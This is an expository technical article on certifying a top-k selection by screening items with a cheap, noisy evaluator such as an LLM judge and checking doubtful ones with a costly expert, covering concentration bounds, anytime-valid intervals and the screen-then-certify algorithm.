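# Certifying a top-k set with a cheap and a costly evaluator

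## What does it take to certify a top-k set with two evaluators?

Top-k selection is the task of finding the k best items in a larger collection, such as the ten most useful documents in an archive. If the quality of every item is known, sorting is enough. The task becomes hard when good measurements are expensive. Many teams have a fast evaluator that makes errors, such as a language model that grades answers (an LLM judge), and a slow one that they trust, such as a panel of experts. They can score every item with the fast evaluator, then use the slow one to check the items whose place in the top k is still in doubt. The difficulty is knowing how likely the final selection is to be right.

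*Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) gave the problem a general form. There are n items, and each item x has an initially unknown true value v(x) between 0 and 1. The top-k set consists of the k items with the highest values, in no particular order. The value of the k-th best item is the threshold t*. The cheap evaluator, which Oettershagen calls a weak oracle and others call a proxy, returns a fresh random score each time it is used on an item. The costly evaluator, or strong oracle, returns v(x) itself. One use of either evaluator on one item is a call. *Improved Algorithms for Clustering with Noisy Distance Oracles* (2026) uses the same pairing for clustering, with a costly oracle that gives exact distances between points and a cheap one that gives distances that may be wrong.

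An algorithm for this problem makes calls of both sorts, stops, and returns k items. It must satisfy

P(returned set = true top-k set) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses δ. With δ = .05, at most one run in twenty may return a wrong set. This is a PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"), although nothing about it is approximate here: a set with one wrong member counts as a failure, however little value the mistake costs. The probability refers to the luck of the cheap scores. The values themselves are fixed, and the promise has to hold for every way they could lie, including the awkward cases where many items crowd around t*. To certify a set is to stop only when the evidence rules out every other set, apart from the runs that δ allows to go wrong.

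Calling the costly evaluator on each of the n items meets the guarantee with no error, so the aim is to meet it with as few of those calls as possible.

### Two uses

Expert review is the most familiar case. Oettershagen mentions legal compliance, medical triage and content moderation, where a classifier can score every document and a specialist has to read the borderline ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly treats expert ratings in AI evaluation as the quantity of interest and LLM ratings as inexpensive auxiliary measurements, whereas the common practice is to check an LLM judge against experts once and then stop consulting them.

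The other use involves no people. A developer may want to know which training examples contribute most to a model. One measure of this is the Shapley value. If the training examples are added one at a time and the model is retrained at each step, an example's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it is added, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly for n examples takes on the order of 2ⁿ trainings. Sampling T random orders reduces that to the order of T × n, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains. Oettershagen used such sampling for both evaluators in an experiment on finding the 10 most valuable of 100 newsgroup documents. The cheap evaluator ran 64 rounds of sampling and the costly one ran 8,192. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so running 128 times as many rounds made the costly evaluator's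 error about eleven times smaller.

### An example with eight answers

Suppose a user wants the best three of eight answers, so k = 3. For each answer, the table lists the true value, which only the costly evaluator can measure, and the average of several cheap scores. Each average has an interval of radius ε = .10 around it that should contain the true value.

| Answer | True value v(x) | Cheap average | Interval [L(x), U(x)] |
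|---|---|---|---|
| A | .92 | .90 | [.80, 1.00] |
| B | .81 | .84 | [.74, .94] |
| C | .70 | .66 | [.56, .76] |
| D | .66 | .71 | [.61, .81] |
| E | .58 | .55 | [.45, .65] |
| F | .45 | .47 | [.37, .57] |
| G | .28 | .27 | [.17, .37] |
| H | .15 | .18 | [.08, .28] |

The true top-3 set is A, B and C, and the threshold t* is .70. Sorting by the cheap evaluator's averages wrongly returns A, B and D.

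The cheap evaluator did well by most standards. No average is off by more than .05, every interval contains its true value, and the rank correlation between the two orders (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is .98. The set is wrong because C came out .04 too low and D .05 too high, while C's true lead over D is only .04. If the user had asked for the best two or the best four, the same scores would have given the right set. Getting the right set depends on accuracy at the boundary, which an overall correlation hardly measures.

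Real judges do much worse than this one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and kept the answer with the highest score. The kept answer was the best of the four for 31.6% of the prompts, against 25% for a random pick, and the selection achieved 21.0% of the improvement over chance that a perfect selector would have made. The correlation between judge scores and reference scores was .47 across the whole dataset but .27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts were easy. Part of the loss came from the scoring format, since the judge used only about twenty distinct scores and tied two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test on pairs of answers, some of them very easy, asking the judge which answer was better raised the share of the possible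 improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Newer judges still have this problem. In *DSArena* (2026), people compared data-analysis reports by twelve models without knowing which model wrote which. Three recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, voted on 500 of the same comparisons, and the leaderboards built from their votes had rank correlations of only .455 to .643 with the human leaderboard. Strong judges also disagree with each other. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade research proposals from eleven systems. When all the systems ran on GPT-6 Astra, the system Dr. Claw ranked fourth for soundness when GPT-6 Astra was the judge and eighth when Claude Opus 5.5 was, so its place in the top four depended on the judge.

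Even a single judge may not pick the same top outputs each time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which one judge scored the same eight outputs three times for each of 39 tables. The set of top-scoring outputs was the same all three times for 16 tables, or 41%.

Sending everything to the costly evaluator avoids these errors, but few can afford it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of automatic translation grading, estimates that having one professional expert grade 10,000 translated segments costs about $48,920, compared with about $85 for GPT-5.4. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts made nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, at over an hour per comparison, or roughly a working year of expert time per model. Much of such effort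 also goes to items that had no real chance of making the top k. In the eight-answer example, the interval for H ends at .28 while those for A, B and D all start above .60, so having an expert read H could not change the top three.

### Why a set and not an order

A full ranking would be more informative than a top-k set, but it takes more data. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out the difference for noisy comparisons between pairs of items. To find the top-k set, the data must resolve only the gap between the k-th item and the next. A full order amounts to knowing the top-k set for every k, so the data must resolve the gap between every pair of neighbours, and the narrowest gap determines how many comparisons are needed. The number of comparisons grows as n log n divided by the square of the relevant gap. If the same scaling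 held for the eight answers, finding the top two (a gap of .11 between B and C) would take between an eighth and a seventh of the data needed for the full order, which has to resolve the .04 gap between C and D. The saving is smaller for the top three, because the narrowest gap is at the boundary, but the user still doesn't have to settle whether A beats B.

Fine distinctions in a ranking are often noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had its judge repeat the same evaluations ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the mean scores was about as large as the typical difference between neighbouring models, and the benchmark recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers. A top-k set has the same problem only at the boundary between ranks k and k+1.

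### Items that one call settles, and items that are averages

A single costly call can reveal the exact value of an answer or a document. For example, once an expert reads C and scores it .70, C's value is known to be .70. Certifying the top-k set therefore never requires more than n costly calls, one for each item.

The value of a model, a prompt or a whole AI system, by contrast, is an average over many cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who wants the best of several customer-service configurations. A configuration's value is the mean score that human auditors would give it over all the cases it could handle. Each audit covers one case, so it gives a single draw from a distribution with that mean. Suppose models C and D solve 70% and 66% of cases, and an expert checks one unrelated case for each. D would look better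 than C about one time in five, C would look better about one time in four, and otherwise they would tie. Even with roughly a thousand independent cases per model, the margin of error of an ordinary 95% interval for the difference would be about .04, as large as the gap itself. The number of costly calls is therefore not capped at n, and it keeps growing as the gap narrows.

When ranking systems rather than answers, one can save effort by judging fewer cases per system as well as by skipping some items entirely. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) spent more than 4,000 expert hours grading six models on 413 business questions. They found afterwards that about 150 questions would have been enough to establish the ranking, though they could not have known that when they began.

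One costly call can determine an average exactly on a fixed benchmark, if "value" means the score on just those 413 questions and one call means grading them all. Similarly, in Oettershagen's data-valuation experiment, 8,192 rounds of sampling count as one costly call, and the result is treated as the true value.

### What the basic model assumes

Oettershagen's model applies to items whose value can be determined with one call to the costly evaluator. It assumes nothing about how the values are distributed, but k must be fixed in advance. Finding every item that scores above .8, for instance, is a separate problem. The model depends mostly on three further assumptions.

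**Cheap scores are unbiased and independent.** An item's expected cheap score equals its true value v(x), and repeated calls are independent draws from the same distribution, so averaging enough calls brings the estimate arbitrarily close to v(x). For Shapley values this is nearly true by construction, since both evaluators run the same estimator for different lengths of time. For LLM judges it is a strong assumption. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that their scores vary from run to run across several tasks, but if the scores vary around the wrong value, averaging does not remove the error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that even stable scores need not agree with human ones. Making a judge deterministic does not help, because a second call repeats the first and adds no information. *Rating Roulette* also found that doing so lowered agreement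 with human ratings.

**The proofs assume that the costly evaluator is exact.** Oettershagen notes that they extend to a slightly noisy one if the user sets aside part of δ for its errors. Human experts can be noisier than that. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, only five percentage points more than an automated grader and an expert did. In EuroExec, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two experts ordering the same six answers was between .34 and .43, depending on the grading method.

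Systematic preferences are different, because v(x) is defined as the costly evaluator's judgment and therefore includes them. DSArena has 37 comparisons in which, according to the judges, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while each judge chose it at least two thirds of the time. This comparison favors the judges, because they also decided which report was more correct. Still, a team that uses such votes as its costly evaluator is treating attractive figures as part of quality, and its certified top-k set will reflect that.

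**Only costly calls count.** Oettershagen argues that expert time is often scarce in a way that its price relative to computing doesn't capture. This is reasonable at the translation prices, where 10,000 cheap scores cost as much as 17 expert ones. It is less reasonable in the setting of Ao and colleagues, whose illustrative prices are $0.01 for a judge score and $0.20 for a human audit. Twenty judge scores for an item cost as much as one human audit of it, so an algorithm that treats cheap calls as free could easily spend more on screening than it saves on audits.

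## How do cheap scores become intervals that hold for every item?

In the eight-answer example, the intervals were given. To build one, a user calls the cheap evaluator N times on the same item, averages the N scores and calculates the radius ε, which is how far that average could be from the item's true value. Because the basic model assumes unbiased, independent scores, ε has to cover only random error in the scores.

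### From N scores to a radius

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, applies to any scores between 0 and 1. The chance that an average of N scores misses the true value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). If the user accepts an error probability of δₓ for this item, setting the bound equal to δₓ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δₓ) / (2N) ).

With 12 scores and δₓ = .05, the radius is .39. Answer C, whose average was .66, would get an interval from .27 to 1. Halving the radius takes four times as many scores.

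The formula is this wide because it has to cover the worst case, an item that scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The standard deviation σ of such scores is .5, and most judges are steadier than that. If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and the user knows σ, a narrower radius is valid:

ε = σ √( 2 ln(2/δₓ) / N ).

Setting σ = .5 in this formula gives Hoeffding's radius. With σ = .1 the radius is a fifth as large, so reaching the same precision takes a twenty-fifth as many scores. Hoeffding's radius is proportional to the width of the range, so σ = .1 also works for non-Gaussian noise if an item's scores are known to always fall within a band .2 wide.

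Usually the user doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from the scores. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound for this case. Applied to both ends of the interval, it gives

ε = √( 2V ln(4/δₓ) / N ) + 7 ln(4/δₓ) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The first term is close to the Gaussian formula. The second allows for the possibility that the sample variance is misleading, and it is large when N is small. Suppose a judge gives an item 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1 in the other, so that the true mean is .01. Twelve scores will all be 0 about 89% of the time. The sample variance is then zero, and a user who put it into the Gaussian formula would get an interval of no width around the wrong value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated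 a shortcut of this kind on the same distribution, and its intervals missed the true mean too often.

### Making all the intervals hold at once

Screening needs joint validity, meaning that all n intervals contain their true values at the same time. A single interval that misses its true value can make the certified set wrong. Suppose C's interval had come out as [.40, .60] instead of [.56, .76]. The intervals for A, B and D all start above .60, so C would seem worse than all three. The user would drop C without showing it to the expert and certify the wrong set.

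If eight independent intervals each miss 5% of the time, at least one misses in 34% of runs. With 10,000 such intervals, about 500 miss in every run.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each item an equal share of the permitted chance of error, δₓ = δ/n. The chance that at least one of the n intervals misses is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is now δ. This holds even if the errors on different items are related.

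The correction increases the number of scores per item slowly as n grows, because δₓ appears only inside a logarithm. Dividing δ by n changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2n/δ), an increase of ln n. For δ = .05 and n = 10,000, the logarithm grows from 3.7 to 12.9, so each item needs 3.5 times as many scores as a single item would. Going from 10,000 items to 100,000 adds another 2.3 to the logarithm, which means 18% more scores per item. For eight answers the logarithm is 5.8. With Gaussian noise and σ = .1, twelve scores per answer are then enough for the radius of .10 in the example, whereas Hoeffding's formula would require 289.

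A better division of δ would not help much. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) notes that the correction is exact in the worst case, when no two errors happen together. If the items are independent, each could have an error probability of 5.13 in a million instead of 5, which narrows the intervals by about 0.1%. Requiring all the intervals to hold at once is a larger source of conservatism, because some errors don't change the returned set. For example, if H's interval came out too low, H would still be outside the top three. The true chance of returning a wrong set can therefore be well below δ.

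### What twelve scores can settle

Oettershagen simulated 10,000 items with twelve cheap scores per item and Gaussian noise with σ = .1. The table shows what each formula gives in that setting with δ = .05. It also includes Bennett's inequality, which Maurer and Pontil use as a benchmark. This inequality applies to scores between 0 and 1 when the user knows σ but not the shape of the noise.

| Formula | What it assumes about the scores | Radius with 12 scores | Scores needed for a radius of .05 |
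|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and 1 | .73 | 2,580 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and 1, with σ estimated as .1 | 3.03 | 960 |
| Bennett | Between 0 and 1, with σ known to be .1 | .50 | 245 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian noise, with σ known to be .1 | .15 | 103 |

Two intervals can be separate only if their averages are more than two radii apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of .5 or more can't separate any items, so the first three formulas are useless with twelve scores. Empirical Bernstein gives the widest intervals here, although they become narrower than Hoeffding's at about 250 scores per item. The noise is the same in every row, so whether screening works at all depends on what the user can safely assume about that noise.

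Better mathematics can't remove this dependence. Suppose a judge gives an answer .66 twelve times in a row. Without an assumption about the noise, the user can't rule out that the judge gives .66 only 37% of the time and 1 otherwise, which would make the true mean .87. The probability of twelve scores of .66 would then be 6.6 in a million. This is more than the error probability of 5 in a million allowed for each of the 10,000 items, so a valid interval has to include .87. It also has to include .24, which would be the mean if the judge's other score were 0 instead of 1. The interval's radius is therefore at least .31, even though all twelve scores are identical.

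Oettershagen's paper gives empirical Bernstein as an example of a valid radius, but neither that formula nor Hoeffding's could have ruled out a single item in the simulation. Screening settled about 8,200 of the 10,000 items, so the intervals must have been much narrower than either formula gives, like those that known Gaussian noise allows. A team whose judge has unknown noise should not expect to settle as many items from twelve scores.

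At the translation prices quoted earlier, 2,580 cheap scores cost about $22 per item, more than four times as much as having the expert grade it. The 103 scores that suffice under Gaussian noise cost about 88 cents per item.

Knowing σ matters less as the number of scores grows. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives an empirical-Bernstein interval that estimates σ from the data. Its radius approaches the one given by the Gaussian formula for large N, but with twelve scores and 10,000 items it also exceeds 1.

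### Looking more than once

All the formulas so far require the user to fix N in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the user starts with a few scores, looks at the intervals, and collects more when too many items are still in doubt. A fixed-N interval has a small chance of missing the true value at each N, so the chance of at least one miss grows with each look. The stopping rule makes this worse, because an interval that misses the true value can make two items look separate and lead the user to stop.

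Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive raises the chance of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered a trial of two equally good treatments, using a test with a 5% error rate. If researchers run the test at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. It rises to 19% with 10 tests and 37% with 100, and with unlimited tests a false positive is certain. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated surveys where nothing had any effect. Checking an ordinary test after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, produced a false positive in about 35% of the surveys.

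With probability at least 1 − δₓ, an anytime-valid sequence of intervals contains an item's true value at every sample size N. An ordinary interval has that probability only at each N separately, so, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference is whether "for all N" is inside or outside the probability statement. With anytime-valid intervals, the user can look after every score and stop for any reason. In the survey simulations, a test built this way kept false positives below 5%. Setting δₓ = δ/n for each of the n items makes the intervals hold for all items and all sample sizes together, with probability at least 1 − δ.

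For noise with known σ, one of the formulas of Howard and colleagues gives the radius

ε = (σ/N) √( (N + r) · ln( (N + r) / (r δₓ²) ) ),

where r is a number that the user picks before seeing any scores. It sets the N at which the interval is tightest compared with a fixed-N one.

Anytime validity widens the interval noticeably for a single item but only modestly for many. An ordinary 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, while the anytime-valid one reaches about 3.0 at its tightest. With 10,000 items, the Bonferroni correction already widens the ordinary Gaussian interval to about 4.6 standard errors on each side, and anytime validity increases that only to 5.4. At twelve scores, the anytime-valid radius is .155, which is 6% larger than the .147 given by the simpler Gaussian formula in the table. The difference grows to 12% if the user keeps the same r and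 continues to 1,200 scores.

When σ is unknown, the user can choose either an anytime-valid version of empirical Bernstein or a betting interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain the betting interval through imaginary games, one for each possible value m of the true mean. In each game, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the coming scores at odds that would be fair if the true mean were m. If m is the true mean, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/δₓ units is at most δₓ. The interval therefore consists of every m whose gambler never reached that amount. With 10,000 items and δ = .05, the amount is 200,000 units. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this method with particular ways of betting. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, better bets gave clearly narrower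 intervals than either. The limit of .31 in the example of twelve identical scores still applies to betting intervals, because they too assume nothing about the noise beyond its range.

An anytime-valid sequence also lets the user keep only the values that lie inside every interval so far, since the true value should be in all of them. The resulting interval never widens as scores come in. Howard and colleagues caution that the overlap can become empty, most likely because the mean has drifted. This could happen with an LLM judge if the provider updated the model during scoring.

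### Doubling N until few items are in doubt

For users who don't know how many cheap scores (N) to collect, Oettershagen advises doubling N until the ambiguous set (the items whose place the intervals have not yet settled) fits the budget for costly calls. This is sensible, but the user checks the data after each doubling and decides whether to stop based on the result, so fixed-N intervals at the original level no longer guarantee the stated δ. Oettershagen leaves anytime-valid stopping for this procedure to future work, although the tools for it exist.

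The user can either switch to anytime-valid intervals or divide δ among the looks as well as the items. With at most eight looks, at 12, 24, 48 and so on up to 1,536 scores, each interval gets an error probability of δ/(8n). This raises the logarithm from 12.9 to 15.0, which increases the radius by 8%. Equal shares are somewhat wasteful because successive looks reuse the same scores. For one comparison with five looks, Pocock calculated that each test can use a level of 1.58%, instead of the 1% that equal shares would give.

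If the user can't say how many looks there will be, they can give look j a share 1/(j(j+1)) of each item's error probability, so the first three looks get a half, a sixth and a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many looks there are. *LeapsAndBounds* (2018), which describes a method for choosing algorithm settings, uses them in the same way across both candidates and rounds. With 10,000 items, the radius is 3% wider than the fixed-N radius at the first look and 15% wider at the eighth. The increase stays small because doubling the sample reaches large sizes in few looks. Anytime-valid intervals are a better choice for a user who wants to check after every score, because that many looks would widen the intervals more under this scheme.

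## Which items still need a costly call after screening?

Once every item has an interval, the user can see which items are safely in the top k, which are safely out, and which are still in doubt. The simplest algorithm that uses these intervals is STC (screen-then-certify), which Oettershagen treats as a baseline. It sorts the items once and then makes a costly call on each one still in doubt.

### Sorting the items

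STC starts by finding two numbers. Lₖ is the k-th largest of the n lower bounds, and Uₖ is the k-th largest of the n upper bounds. The range from Lₖ to Uₖ is the threshold band. Each item then goes into one of three groups:

- If L(x) > Uₖ, the whole interval lies above the band and x is certainly in the top k.
- If U(x) < Lₖ, the whole interval lies below the band and x is certainly out.
- Every other item belongs to the ambiguous set A.

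The user makes a costly call on every item in the ambiguous set. STC then returns the items that are certainly in the top k and fills the remaining places with the ambiguous items that the costly evaluator scored best.

In the eight-answer example with k = 3, the three largest lower bounds are .80 (answer A), .74 (B) and .61 (D). The same three answers have the largest upper bounds, which are 1.00, .94 and .81. The band therefore runs from .61 to .81. The intervals for F, G and H end below .61, so those answers are ruled out. No interval starts above .81, so answers A to E are all ambiguous, and STC sends them to the expert. Their exact values are .92, .81, .70, .66 and .58, so STC returns A, B and C. Sorting by the cheap evaluator's averages had wrongly put D in the top three instead of C.

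The band is older than STC. Computer scientists have long studied explorable uncertainty, where each number lies in a known interval and a query reveals its exact value. In *Round-Competitive Algorithms for Uncertainty Problems with Parallel Queries*, Erlebach and de Lima (2021) use the same band, which they call the target area, to find the i-th smallest value. They credit Kahan (1991) with the observation that, until the i-th value and all items that share it are known, at least one unqueried item has an interval that covers the whole band. In the example, that item is D, whose interval is exactly [.61, .81]. The intervals in this older work are certain to be correct, while those in Oettershagen's setting come from noisy scores and are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Once the intervals are set, the rest works the same way.

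### Why the returned set is exact

Suppose that all n intervals contain their true values. The threshold t* must then lie inside the band, for two reasons.

1. Each of the true top k items has a value of at least t*, and its upper bound is at least as high as its value. At least k upper bounds are therefore t* or more, which means that Uₖ ≥ t*.
2. If Lₖ were above t*, then k items would have lower bounds above t*, and so k items would have values above t*. But at most k − 1 items can be better than the k-th best. So Lₖ ≤ t*.

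An item that STC counts as certainly in belongs to the top k because v(x) ≥ L(x) > Uₖ ≥ t*. An item that STC counts as certainly out is not in the top k because v(x) ≤ U(x) < Lₖ ≤ t*. The remaining members of the top k must be in the ambiguous set, and the costly calls identify them.

STC can therefore return a wrong set only when some interval misses the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. Costly calls cannot always correct such a miss, because STC never makes them on items it has marked as settled.

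### A better test for the items at the top

STC makes at least one costly call even when the intervals already determine the top-k set, because the ambiguous set as Oettershagen defines it always contains the item with the k-th largest upper bound, Uₖ. This item is never certainly in, because its lower bound can't be higher than Uₖ, and it is never certainly out, because Uₖ is at least as large as Lₖ.

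STC can make more than one unnecessary call in this way. Suppose the user wanted the best six of the eight answers and the radius were .09 instead of .10. The intervals for answers A to F would all start at .38 or higher, while those for G and H would end at .36 or lower, so the top six would be certain. But U₆ would be .56, the upper end of F's interval. Neither E's interval nor F's starts above that, so STC would send both answers to the expert.

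Comparing each lower bound with Uₖ₊₁, the (k+1)-th largest upper bound, removes this waste. At most k items have upper bounds above Uₖ₊₁. If L(x) > Uₖ₊₁, then x is one of them, so at most k − 1 other items could be as good as x, and x must be in the top k. The test for ruling items out stays the same.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used an equivalent rule to select the best k of n control policies, such as ways to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Their procedure estimates each policy's performance from repeated trials. It accepts a policy once its lower bound is better than the upper bounds of at least n − k others, and discards it once its upper bound is worse than the lower bounds of at least k others. Only undecided policies get more trials.

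With k = 3, the fourth-largest upper bound in the example is C's, at .76. A's interval starts above that, at .80, so A is now certainly in the top three. B's starts at .74, so B stays in doubt. The expert reads B, C, D and E, which is four answers instead of five.

No test that uses only the intervals can settle more items than this one. If L(x) is at or below Uₖ₊₁, at least k other items have upper bounds at or above L(x). Those items could all be at the top of their intervals while x is at the bottom of its own, in which case x would miss the top k or at best tie for last place in it. The same reasoning works for items that are not certainly out. *Certify the Decision, Not Every Score* (Sui and Tang, 2026) proves a matching result for the whole set. Its method picks candidates, such as algorithms or energy schedules, with the lowest average loss in their worst scenarios. The choice is certain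 exactly when the worst possible score of every selected candidate is better than the best possible score of every rejected one.

One half of that result holds only if the values can vary separately. Suppose two AI systems share a component of unknown quality, and one of them is otherwise .05 better. Their intervals could overlap widely even though we know which system is better. Screening by intervals doesn't use this knowledge, so it would send both systems to the costly evaluator.

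The improved version of STC is also the best possible method when a user must place all the costly calls at once, for example by sending a single batch to an outside panel. Merino and Soto (2019) studied this situation in *The minimum cost query problem on matroids with uncertainty areas*, for a broad class of problems that includes finding the k smallest numbers in a list. They proved that a call on a settled item never helps and that calls on all the unsettled items always suffice. They also showed that, when the uncertainty takes the form of intervals, the smallest set of calls guaranteed to suffice is unique.

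For top-k selection, that smallest set contains every unsettled item. If the user leaves one out, the other items' values can always fall so that the cutoff for the top k lies inside the missing item's interval. For example, if the batch left out E, the expert might score D at .62 and C at .60. E could still be anywhere from .45 to .65, so the user couldn't tell whether D or E is third.

### How many items can be ambiguous?

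The user can count the ambiguous items after screening, before making any costly call. Predicting the number before screening is harder, because it depends on how many true values lie close to the threshold t*. Oettershagen measures this by the near-tie mass m(η), the number of items whose value is within η of t*. The k-th best item has value t*, so m(η) is at least 1.

When all the intervals are valid, the ambiguous set contains at most m(4ε_max) items, where ε_max is the largest radius. The proof uses the fact that a valid interval of radius ε is 2ε long, so both ends are within 2ε of the true value.

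1. The true top k items have values of at least t*, so their lower bounds are at least t* − 2ε_max. There are k of them, so Lₖ ≥ t* − 2ε_max.
2. At most k − 1 items have values above t*. All the others have upper bounds of at most t* + 2ε_max, so Uₖ ≤ t* + 2ε_max.
3. An ambiguous item has U(x) ≥ Lₖ ≥ t* − 2ε_max. Its value is at most 2ε_max below its upper bound, so v(x) ≥ t* − 4ε_max.
4. An ambiguous item also has L(x) ≤ Uₖ ≤ t* + 2ε_max. Its value is at most 2ε_max above its lower bound, so v(x) ≤ t* + 4ε_max.

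Every ambiguous item therefore has a value within 4ε_max of the threshold. The improved test only removes items from the ambiguous set, so the bound still holds.

The number 4 can't be reduced without further assumptions. Suppose every radius is ε and the cheap evaluator underrates the k-th best item by ε, the most that a valid interval allows. That item's interval then runs from t* − 2ε to t*, and if the other top items have higher lower bounds, Lₖ is t* − 2ε. If the cheap evaluator also overrates an item worth t* − 4ε by ε, that item's interval runs from t* − 4ε to t* − 2ε. The upper end just touches the band, so the item is ambiguous.

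This can happen to many items at once. Suppose we search for the single best of 1,000 items, using intervals with a radius of .05. The best item is worth .90, but its cheap average is .85, so its interval is [.80, .90]. The other 999 are each worth .71, but their cheap averages are .76, so their intervals are [.71, .81]. All the intervals are valid, and they all overlap between .80 and .81. STC makes 1,000 costly calls, although one call on the best item would have been enough.

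Such a coincidence is very unlikely if the errors are independent. The radius has to cover the largest error among all n items, so most errors are much smaller. If those smaller errors were negligible, the k-th best item's interval would start at about t* − ε, and an item would stay ambiguous only if its value plus ε was at least t* − ε. The ambiguous items would then be roughly those within 2ε of the threshold. The table compares these numbers for the eight answers, for every possible k.

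| k | Calls by STC | Calls with the improved test | m(.10), within ε | m(.20), within 2ε | m(.40), within 4ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The number of items within 2ε never differs from the number of calls STC makes by more than one. The guaranteed limit, m(.40), is always one to three calls too high.

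The bound can be looser still if the radii differ. ε_max is the largest radius of any item, so a single item with very erratic scores can raise m(4ε_max) to n, even if its wide interval doesn't change which other items are settled.

### What more cheap calls can achieve

For a large collection, the near-tie mass depends on how densely the values are packed around the threshold. Let f be the density of values there, meaning the share of items per unit of value. About 2η·f·n items then lie within η of t*, so the bound on costly calls is about

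m(4ε) ≈ 8·ε·f·n.

The bound is proportional to n because a larger collection has more items near the threshold. In Oettershagen's simulations, which kept the density fixed, the number of ambiguous items rose from about 1,800 out of 10,000 to about 53,000 out of 300,000, or 18% in both cases.

The bound on costly calls is also proportional to ε, and halving ε takes four times as many cheap calls. Suppose that 10,000 values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that f = 1, and that the noise is Gaussian with σ = .1. With 103 cheap scores per item, the radius ε is .05 and the bound is 4,000 costly calls. Lowering the bound to 2,000 takes 413 scores per item, and lowering it to 1,000 takes about 1,650. The first reduction adds 3.1 million cheap scores and lowers the bound by 2,000. The second adds 12.4 million and lowers it by 1,000, which is eight times as many cheap scores for each costly call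 removed from the bound.

These figures apply when the threshold is well inside the range of values. If the user wants only the best 100 of the 10,000, few items are above the threshold, and the bound at a radius of .05 falls from 4,000 to about 2,100. The figures also apply only when every item gets the same number of cheap scores, even though a few scores would have settled many of the items.

The formula stops working once 4ε is smaller than the typical distance between neighbouring values near the threshold. Whether any items still need a costly call then depends on the gap between the k-th item and the next. In the eight-answer example, C leads D by .04. Once the radius is below .01, their intervals are each less than .02 long and are sure to separate. With the Gaussian noise assumed earlier, that would take about 1,150 cheap scores per answer. If C and D were exactly equal, no number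 of cheap scores would separate them.

### The worst case for any method

STC makes a costly call for every ambiguous item, so a cleverer method might need fewer. However, Oettershagen proved that every method needs Ω(m(ε_max)) costly calls in the worst case, meaning at least some fixed fraction of m(ε_max).

The proof constructs a case in which the intervals don't show which answers are best. Suppose the cheap evaluator gave all eight answers an average of .70, so that each has the interval [.60, .80], but three are really worth .75 and the other five .65. The threshold is .75 and all eight values are within .10 of it, so m(.10) = 8. The general construction has m such items, with k of them half a radius above a central value and the rest half a radius below. It also allows any number of further items far enough below that screening removes them.

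Oettershagen argues that a method which skips any of the m items can be wrong. This is slightly too strong if the method knows that exactly three answers are worth .75 and the rest .65. With eight answers, if seven calls find two worth .75 and five worth .65, the remaining answer must be worth .75, so m − 1 calls are enough. The conclusion still holds, because m − 1 is nearly all of m. A real user doesn't know the values in advance and can't skip even the last call, because the eighth answer could be worth .62, and then one of the .65 answers would belong in the top three.

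Randomised methods need a further argument because they may skip a different answer in each run. Suppose a method skips one of the answers worth .75 in a share s of its runs. If that answer were worth .62 and nothing else changed, the method would get the same data in those runs and return the same set, which is wrong in one of the two cases. Its error probabilities in the two cases therefore add up to at least s. Neither may exceed δ, so s is at most 2δ. The same argument works for an answer worth .65 if its value is raised to .78. With δ = .05, the method has to call on each answer in at least 90% of its runs, so it makes at least 7.2 calls on average for the eight answers.

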